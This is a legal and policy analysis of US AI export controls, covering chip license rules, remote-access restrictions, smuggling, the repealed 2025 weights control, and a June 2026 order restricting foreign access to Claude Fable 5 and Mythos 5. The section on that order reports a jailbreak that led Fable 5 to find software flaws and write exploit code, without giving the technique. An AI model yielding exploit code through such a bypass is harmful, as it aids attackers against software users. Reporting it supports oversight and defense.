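The US government has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the American limits, and three months later it assured the company that sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

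The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. Exporters still need a license, but officials now consider applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

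| Chip | TPP (approximate) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | License review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

To get case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. A Chinese company's subsidiary in another country still faces a presumption of denial, so the company may have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

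These terms matter to the fourth premise because they show what the government is trying to protect. The rule's stated aim is to maintain American technological superiority, and most of its conditions concern American supply and the security of the buyer's site. The buyer may not use the chips for prohibited military or weapons purposes, but it does not have to test its models for dangerous capabilities or add safeguards to them. California could argue that selling H200s on these terms serves a different goal from SB 53.

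Licensed sales to China have stopped for now. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter of 2026. On November 17 it told investors that it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The US government had not withdrawn its approval, so the halt was Nvidia's decision.

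Congress may soon impose stricter rules. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott approved adding three chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines. None of the three had become law by early December.

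### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power over the internet from a data center in Malaysia or Singapore. Before November 2026, no general rule clearly required a license for this, although the May 2025 guidance warned against it in military and weapons cases.

BIS added a rule on remote access to advanced chips on November 19, 2026. A company now needs a license to export, re-export or transfer these chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data center changes how it uses chips it already owns. A Malaysian operator that bought its chips to serve local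 customers may therefore need a license before it rents them to a Chinese company.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, counting all the chips in one data center or in several that pool their resources. This threshold seems to let a Chinese company rent smaller clusters from unconnected operators. Those clusters would be less useful for training a very large model, which normally needs many chips working closely together, but they could still run finished models for customers.

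Data centers that already rent this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS fears buyers there will pass them on to China. Companies with an American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment, which keeps the burden on American businesses small. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

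The rule may be vulnerable in court. ECRA authorizes BIS to control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but a customer who rents computing time receives no chip. To avoid this problem, BIS regulated the chips' use instead of the rental, but a cloud company could argue that this stretches the statute. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. It does not appear to have become law by early December. The AI Overwatch Act also contains language aimed at the same practice.

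Remote-access rules come closer to regulating speech than a ban on shipping hardware does, because customers may use the rented chips to produce text. They are still very different from an order about who may question a model, because customers bring their own models, the rules apply regardless of what those models write, and the threshold is far above what an individual user would need.

### Estimates of smuggling

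Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Estimates of the trade's size are rough because nobody can observe it directly. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

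SemiAnalysis gives a much larger total. It says its data show that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, AIAIAI.FYI reports. That is about a million chips if each takes about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. This does not necessarily conflict with Grunewald and Fist's estimate, because theirs covered a single year and the trade may have grown since.

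Smuggling a million chips would be a serious breach of the controls, but it would not prove them useless. Smugglers charge extra, and their customers may struggle to get repairs or to assemble enough identical chips for one large cluster. To judge the controls' effect, a court would also need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. That number could be several million, but it is a guess, because those companies have not been able to order freely since 2022.

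Because of the leak, a developer could also propose a specific improvement, as *Playboy* and *Ashcroft* allow. The developer could cite the Chip Security Act and argue that tracking would expose chips that leave their approved location. The technology exists: Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require certain cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track their processors for government audits. California could reply that smugglers will look for ways to disable the tracking, and that it does nothing about the chips already in China.

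### The gap in computing power

The clearest sign that the controls have had an effect is the shortage of computing power in China. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for each unit of electricity.

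The controls probably explain part of this. They keep Nvidia's fastest chips out of the legal Chinese market, and related rules restrict the machines that Huawei's suppliers would need to make better ones. But American companies also spend far more than anyone else. According to an International Energy Agency report cited by ABC News, five large technology companies' capital investments exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and were expected to rise 75% in 2026. Colossus 2 might be much bigger than any Chinese site even if Chinese companies could buy whatever they wanted.

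A comparison of two sites is also weak evidence of national totals. A country can have many medium-sized data centers and no very large one, and the comparison leaves out smuggled chips at other sites and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Huawei's chips are good enough for some commercial work. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. That work involves running a finished model, which is easier to spread over many slower chips than training one. Critics would say the controls gave Huawei a protected market and made Chinese companies write software for its chips sooner than they otherwise would have. Supporters could answer that the Chinese government wanted independence from Nvidia anyway. Both may be right, and DeepSeek's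 use of the chips fits either view.

### The lag in models

The gap between models is much smaller than the gap between data centers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated the gap between models using benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

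Export controls do not limit how many chips Amazon can use in the United States, yet its model, Ergo, trails the Chinese one. This makes it hard to attribute the Chinese lag to chips alone. A developer's skill, data and willingness to publish its best work evidently matter as well. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released, so the gap between the best American and Chinese systems may be greater than three months.

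The lag also depends on what the test measures. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), put the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. These skills are more relevant to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk than a general benchmark score is, because the definition includes large cyberattacks. A six-month delay could give companies time to fix software flaws before attackers can download a model that finds them.

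### The outcome without controls

Chip controls can reduce catastrophic risk only if they leave foreign developers with less computing power, the shortage leads those developers to build dangerous models later or not at all, and the delay prevents some harm. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good, because Chinese companies pay smugglers, rent chips abroad and use slower domestic processors, which they would have less reason to do if they could buy Nvidia's best chips legally.

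The second step is much less certain, because nobody knows where Chinese developers would be without the controls. A three-month lag may mean that the controls have barely slowed them, or that the leading models would be Chinese if the controls didn't exist. The observed lag is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the controls achieved.

Researchers cannot easily learn this from the changes in policy. The ban on H20 sales lasted about three months, which is short compared with the time it takes to install chips and train a model on them, and Chinese companies could draw on stockpiles during the ban. Developers everywhere were also finding ways to train better models with less computing power, and Chinese companies can learn from American models by studying their answers. If Chinese models improved after the H200 sales began, researchers could not tell how much the new chips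 had contributed.

The third step depends on which dangers come from developers abroad, which the lag figures do not measure. A safety report in California could prevent some disasters that a chip shortage in Inner Mongolia would not, and vice versa.

Under strict scrutiny, this uncertainty hurts California, which bears the burden of proof. The state could not meet that burden just by pointing to smuggling. Its better evidence is that a Chinese company came within about three months of the leading public models while American chip controls were in force, and then let anyone download its model. The developer would have to reply that stricter controls would have prevented this, which the figures so far do not establish either.

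## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and its control on model weights

Limits on chips don't stop someone from copying a finished model and sending it abroad. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country and to export the weights of the most powerful closed-weight models. BIS repealed the rule in November 2026 without ever enforcing it. A developer could still propose a similar rule as a less restrictive alternative, because the rule did not cover published models or ordinary chatbot use.

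### What BIS wanted to prevent

The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warns that AI models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. The first two dangers overlap with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. BIS also wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI, which is not a goal of SB 53.

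BIS planned to allow the best American models on foreign servers only under strict security, and to keep the largest clusters of chips in countries unlikely to pass the chips on. It thought it needed a worldwide license requirement because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the older rules did not cover. BIS considered the risk even greater for weights, since a thief can copy them and send them anywhere at once.

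### Country groups and chip caps

The rule sorted the world into three groups.

| Group | Members | Rules for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No license for companies headquartered in the group, if they certified how they would use the chips |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia and others | License required and normally refused, as before |
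| Everyone else | Most of the world, including India, Poland and Brazil | Small orders without a license, then caps |

BIS chose partner countries that had measures to stop chips from being passed on and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Buyers in these countries had to promise not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by the weights control.

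In the rest of the world, except the embargoed countries, a buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 Nvidia H200s. Larger orders needed a license and counted toward a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. BIS could double the cap for a government that promised to protect the chips.

A data center company could avoid the national cap if BIS approved it as a "validated end user". One form of this approval let a company install the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s per country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep such clusters about a year behind the size it expected the most advanced models to require.

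Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could get a broader approval to build data centers around the world. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H200s could therefore have installed up to 70,000 of them in India.

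Approval came with security conditions. The owner of the chips had to certify that it would follow BIS's guidelines, and had to name the other companies involved in running the data center, including any that provided physical or computer security. If another company operated the chips, it needed approval too. Applicants had to disclose business ties to governments and militaries in embargoed countries, and a company with the broader approval had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. The conditions were meant to prevent theft and resale, and did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

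### How the weights control worked

BIS added a new entry to the Commerce Control List, numbered 4E091, for model weights. A company would have had to work through five points:

1. *Training compute.* The entry covered models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. SB 53 later used the same number.
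2. *Publication.* Only closed-weight models counted.
3. *The best open-weight model.* BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight one. The line would therefore rise as open models improved.
4. *Place of training.* Weights trained abroad were covered if the developer used advanced chips made with American technology or equipment, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips could have needed American permission to send the weights to Egypt.
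5. *Exporter and destination.* Companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries could use an exception for exports to anywhere except an embargoed country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Others needed a license.

Lawyers disagreed about how BIS would treat license applications for weights. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, reported a presumption of approval for the 18 partners and of denial for everyone else. An article on LexBlog reported a presumption of denial for every application. The exception made this disagreement less important, because nearly all the companies outside China that could train such a model were headquartered in the United States or a partner country.

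BIS extended the control to foreign-trained weights because many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. The regulation, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, adapts the wording of BIS's older rules for factories. It covers weights "produced by a complete plant" abroad or by a major component of one. This part of the control would add little to the burden on speech, since foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

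The exemption for weaker closed models made practical sense because licensing a model's export achieves little when the foreign buyer can download a better one for free. The exemption also gave up little control in early 2025, when Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open-weight models, had been trained with only about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. By December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on Raschka's measure. If BIS had kept the rule and judged power by general benchmark scores, each new closed model would have dropped out of the control after roughly three months. The control would mainly have protected the newest models and those that companies had not released.

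### Three invented models

Suppose three American developers, each with its own model, are subject to both the diffusion rule and SB 53.

| Model | Diffusion rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Heron: closed, 3 × 10²⁶ operations | License or exception needed to send the weights abroad | Transparency report required |
| Finch: open, 3 × 10²⁶ operations | No license needed | Transparency report required |
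| Wren: closed, 5 × 10²⁵ operations | No license needed under 4E091 | No transparency report required |

Heron's developer could use the exception to store a copy on its own secure servers in India. To sell a copy to a company in Shanghai, it would need a license, which BIS would normally refuse. People in other countries could still use Heron through an app.

Anyone could download Finch, including a military laboratory in China. If Finch were more powerful than Heron, releasing Finch would also exempt Heron from the control, even though Heron's developer had changed nothing.

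Wren would be exempt from the export control even if its developer had trained it on virus genomes and it was better at designing pathogens than Heron or Finch. SB 53 would not cover Wren either, because both rules use training compute as a rough proxy for danger. The two rules differ most on Finch, which SB 53 covers and the export control does not.

### Why BIS exempted open weights and access

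BIS wrote that exempting open-weight models was "consistent with its general practice". It cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. BIS added that its exemptions would limit the controls to the "starkest risks" at the frontier and leave most AI technology alone. It did not mention free speech in this explanation.

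A developer therefore can't cite the exemption as an official admission that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. Under its stated reasons, BIS could have withdrawn the exemption if officials later decided open-weight models had become too dangerous. BIS generally relies on the published exclusion, and it is unclear whether the Constitution requires that exclusion.

BIS also imposed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send questions to another company's model. The rule controlled where weights and chips were located, so that people around the world could still use the most advanced models. This was consistent with earlier BIS guidance. In 2009 and again in 2014, the agency advised that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to its regulations, according to Wiley's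 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS also held that a company hosting software on an American server did not export it by letting foreigners use it, as long as they could not download it or receive any code.

### Critics and defenders

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Governments also objected, including some American allies. Critics thought it was excessive to restrict sales to friendly countries to keep chips from China. Poland, for example, is a NATO member, but the rule gave it the same default cap as countries with no American alliance. A Polish company that could not get enough Nvidia chips might eventually buy from Huawei, which would leave the United States with less influence over how Poland used AI.

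Defenders replied that a narrower rule would be easy to evade, because chips barred from one country would reach it through another. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 but asked BIS to lower the number of chips that buyers outside the partner group could get without a license, because it worried that smugglers would place many orders just under the limit. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* judged that the concerns behind the rule remained after the government abandoned it.

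Later events partly support the rule's defenders. Smugglers moved large numbers of chips into China, and in November 2026 BIS added license requirements for five countries it considered likely smuggling routes. But the diffusion rule covered far more countries, so this later choice also supports the critics' view that the government could have started with a smaller list.

Most of this dispute has little bearing on the First Amendment comparison, because a cap on Polish data centers burdens almost no speech.

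### Withdrawal and repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, who ran BIS, told his enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic," said it would hold back American innovation, and promised a simpler replacement.

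The Commerce Department's rescission announcement did not repeal the diffusion rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department said in one version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one. It told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May, GAO found that the rule remained legally in effect and that the department's promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

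The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government normally has five years to bring an export case, so a company that relied on the press release still risked later prosecution. Exporters were also unsure which older requirements remained in force. The diffusion rule had moved a 2023 requirement, on chips for companies whose headquarters or parent is in an embargoed country, to a different section of the regulations. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

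A replacement was slow to appear. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described the discussions about the draft as preliminary.

BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in its rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the worldwide license requirement for chips and replaced it with narrower controls. It stated that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". BIS also deleted entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster, and it announced no new control on weights. BIS kept a few other parts of the old rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide power over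 foreign-made chips.

### The weights control as an alternative

Entry 4E091 would be easier to defend under the third premise than any other export control on AI models that BIS has tried. It mainly restricted the private transfer of closed weights, which the government can probably require a license for under *Edler*. It did not require permission to publish a model or to answer foreign users' questions.

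The control is weak on the fourth premise. A terrorist could have downloaded Finch, and a criminal in Ohio could have used Heron, without anyone breaking the rule, because BIS exempted publication and access. Those exemptions also kept the burden on speech low.

The rule also imposed no safety duties at home. Under it, Heron's developer could have released the model to every American without testing it, adding safeguards or reporting an incident. The rule came closest to regulating domestic business when it warned American cloud companies about training a model for the US branch of a foreign-owned company, because the branch might send the weights to its parent (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, 2025).

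BIS's account of the rule's benefits also helps a government defending a safety duty. BIS argued that slowing the spread of weights and chips would allow "the development of safety mitigations" before the most advanced models reached the rest of the world. On this reasoning, the export control gave developers time to make their models safer, but they still had to do that work, and a safety duty is one way to make sure they do.

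The developer's best reply is that the rule's security conditions might have stopped a hostile government from stealing a powerful closed model from a foreign data center. SB 53, by contrast, requires a large developer to publish and follow its own plan for protecting unreleased weights. For weights stored abroad, detailed federal conditions could be more effective than a plan the company wrote itself. But those conditions would not have protected the same weights on a server in Oregon, because storing them there involves no export.

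### What the repeal does to the argument

Until November 2026, a developer challenging a federal safety duty could have argued that the government only needed to enforce an existing rule, much as the alternative in *Playboy* was an existing right to have a channel blocked. Now that the rule has been repealed, the developer would have to ask BIS to write a new one. This makes the alternative less convenient for the federal government, but it is still available because ECRA still gives BIS the authority, and under *Ashcroft* an alternative can go beyond what the government already does.

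BIS never enforced the control before its repeal, so nobody knows how many thefts or transfers it would have prevented. Under strict scrutiny, this lack of evidence would hurt the government's case. A developer could also quote BIS's 2025 statement that export controls "can effectively regulate" the spread of advanced models.

The federal government would answer that it had studied this approach and rejected it. In *TikTok*, a record of considering other options helped the government win, and the Commerce Department had called the diffusion rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But its reasons were mostly about paperwork and American innovation, and it did not find that dangerous people would get closed weights anyway. A developer could argue that the government had dropped a workable control to spare the chip industry and should not now burden AI companies' speech instead. A court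 applying intermediate scrutiny would probably defer to the government's judgment, but under strict scrutiny the government would need stronger evidence than a press release.

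## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The diffusion rule would have left people abroad free to use American models over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and required a license before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had never used export controls to cut off access to a commercial AI model. The order lasted 18 days and is the best evidence so far of how much such a control burdens speech.

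### Release, order and shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. The company considered Mythos 5 better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws.

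Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem on June 11, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

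The next day officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an individual license for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports.

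The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company switched both models off for everyone that night. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the recalled model. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

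### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defense of the order. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort". Another official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

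That last reason does not fit an export control well. If government computers were vulnerable, an American attacker was as much of a problem as a foreign one, yet the order as written let American citizens keep using both models. A second reported motive, mentioned by Hoefer, fits better: officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. But that report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government never raised the matter.

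Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, known flaws. When it later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The company also warned that if the government recalled models over jailbreaks this minor, no frontier developer could release new models.

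Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the government published no evidence against it, and if the tests are right, the order denied foreign attackers very little, because they could use the Chinese model instead.

Hoefer describes two ways a government can decide when to control a model. It can ask whether the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. He takes the second approach seriously because nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread. But a court comparing alternatives under strict scrutiny would find it hard to avoid the first approach, because a control that denies an adversary nothing new does little to serve the government's interest.

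### Easing and withdrawal

On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes these partners as American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under export control, so the model with fewer safeguards became available again first. This made some sense, because Anthropic knew who was using Mythos 5 but not who was using Fable 5.

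Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases the classifier stops the technique Amazon reported, and that blocked requests go to an older, weaker model. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

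Anthropic made four commitments:

- to let the government test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

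Lutnick's June 30 letter gave these promises some force. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks and to report malicious activity, and he reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if the company broke its commitments.

The government dropped the export control in return for a better safeguard, early testing and incident reports, which are the kinds of things a domestic safety duty requires. The control was useful as a threat that got Anthropic to accept these domestic measures, which then protected Americans and foreigners alike. This outcome complicates a developer's claim that the episode proves export controls work.

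### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two sources of authority. One was a section of ECRA that covers emerging technologies essential to national security and lets the government impose interim controls, for example by telling a person that a license is required. The other was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license when an item might reach a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

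Neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from any country, whether or not they had ties to intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

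Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether his department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that they said ECRA requires before the government treats something as an emerging technology. They also asked what would have to change before Commerce lifted the requirement, and whether it had judged other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

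Commerce had often sent "is informed" letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out. Those letters named particular customers or destinations, whereas the June 2026 letter covered every foreign person in the world.

### Whether using a model is an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's authority plausible. He wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to consider three things it might restrict: the weights, particular dangerous answers, or any use of the models.

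Rozenshtein thought a control on weights would fit the law best, because weights are plainly technology. But it would not affect ordinary users, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when someone uses a model online. It would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak. He was much less sure that using a model remotely is an export.

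The letter turned out to restrict the models themselves. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the regulations offer little support for this restriction. For a person in the United States, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release unless it reveals the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights, the design or the code.

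This matches the advice on cloud services that BIS gave in three opinions between 2009 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The House would also have had little reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had power over remote access. Even after the order, BIS avoided treating chip rentals as exports.

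Commerce's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of the technology if users can reproduce much of what the model can do from its answers. A company can attempt this through distillation, by asking the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this.

The Harvard essay compares a chatbot's answers to object code. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that if BIS tolerates that risk, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers a release. A Fable 5 user receives less than someone with a copy of the object code. The analogy is weaker for people overseas, because sending object code abroad can be an export. For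 them, Anthropic would have to rely on the simpler point that only answers cross the border.

### The published exclusion and the status of answers

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked section 734.7, the exclusion for published technology and software. This defense is weak on its own because Anthropic never published the weights, and letting people use a program is different from giving them a copy.

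The exclusion helps Anthropic more if Commerce insists that access reveals the technology. Anthropic could reply that it had offered Fable 5 to the general public, so whatever access reveals was already public. Commerce would have to find something that, for export purposes, a user learns from the model but the public has not. It might point to contract terms that limit what customers do with the answers, because the exclusion covers only material that people can freely pass on. Anthropic's argument would not help with Mythos 5, which few organizations could use.

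Rozenshtein offers the government a different theory, based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If the item is equipment or software for cyberattacks, an answer explaining how to build it might qualify as technology. This theory avoids the dispute over release because the user clearly receives the answer.

But it would not have supported the order Lutnick wrote, which restricted two whole models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help to build. Most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with such an item. Rozenshtein recognized that a ban on all access would need a further justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the safeguards were that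 weak.

The doubts about the order are stronger than the case for it. Rozenshtein's theory could support a narrower rule against giving foreigners certain technical answers, but that rule would restrict speech by subject and invite a First Amendment challenge that is harder to defeat. The order did not single out subjects, but only because it restricted everything the models might write.

This weakness also affects the fifth premise, because an alternative has to be available, and BIS may lack the power to restrict access to a model until Congress passes something like the Remote Access Security Act. Congress could grant that power, so a federal safety duty could still be compared with export controls. But if BIS lacks the power now, a developer could not argue that the government need only use its existing authority.

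### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The first legal challenge to the order came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington, DC on June 23 and said the harm to its business was "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

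MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the order went beyond what ECRA, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions, allow. Its ECRA claim was probably the strongest, for the reasons the Harvard essay gives. ECRA's exemption from much of the Administrative Procedure Act would have been an obstacle to the claim under that statute.

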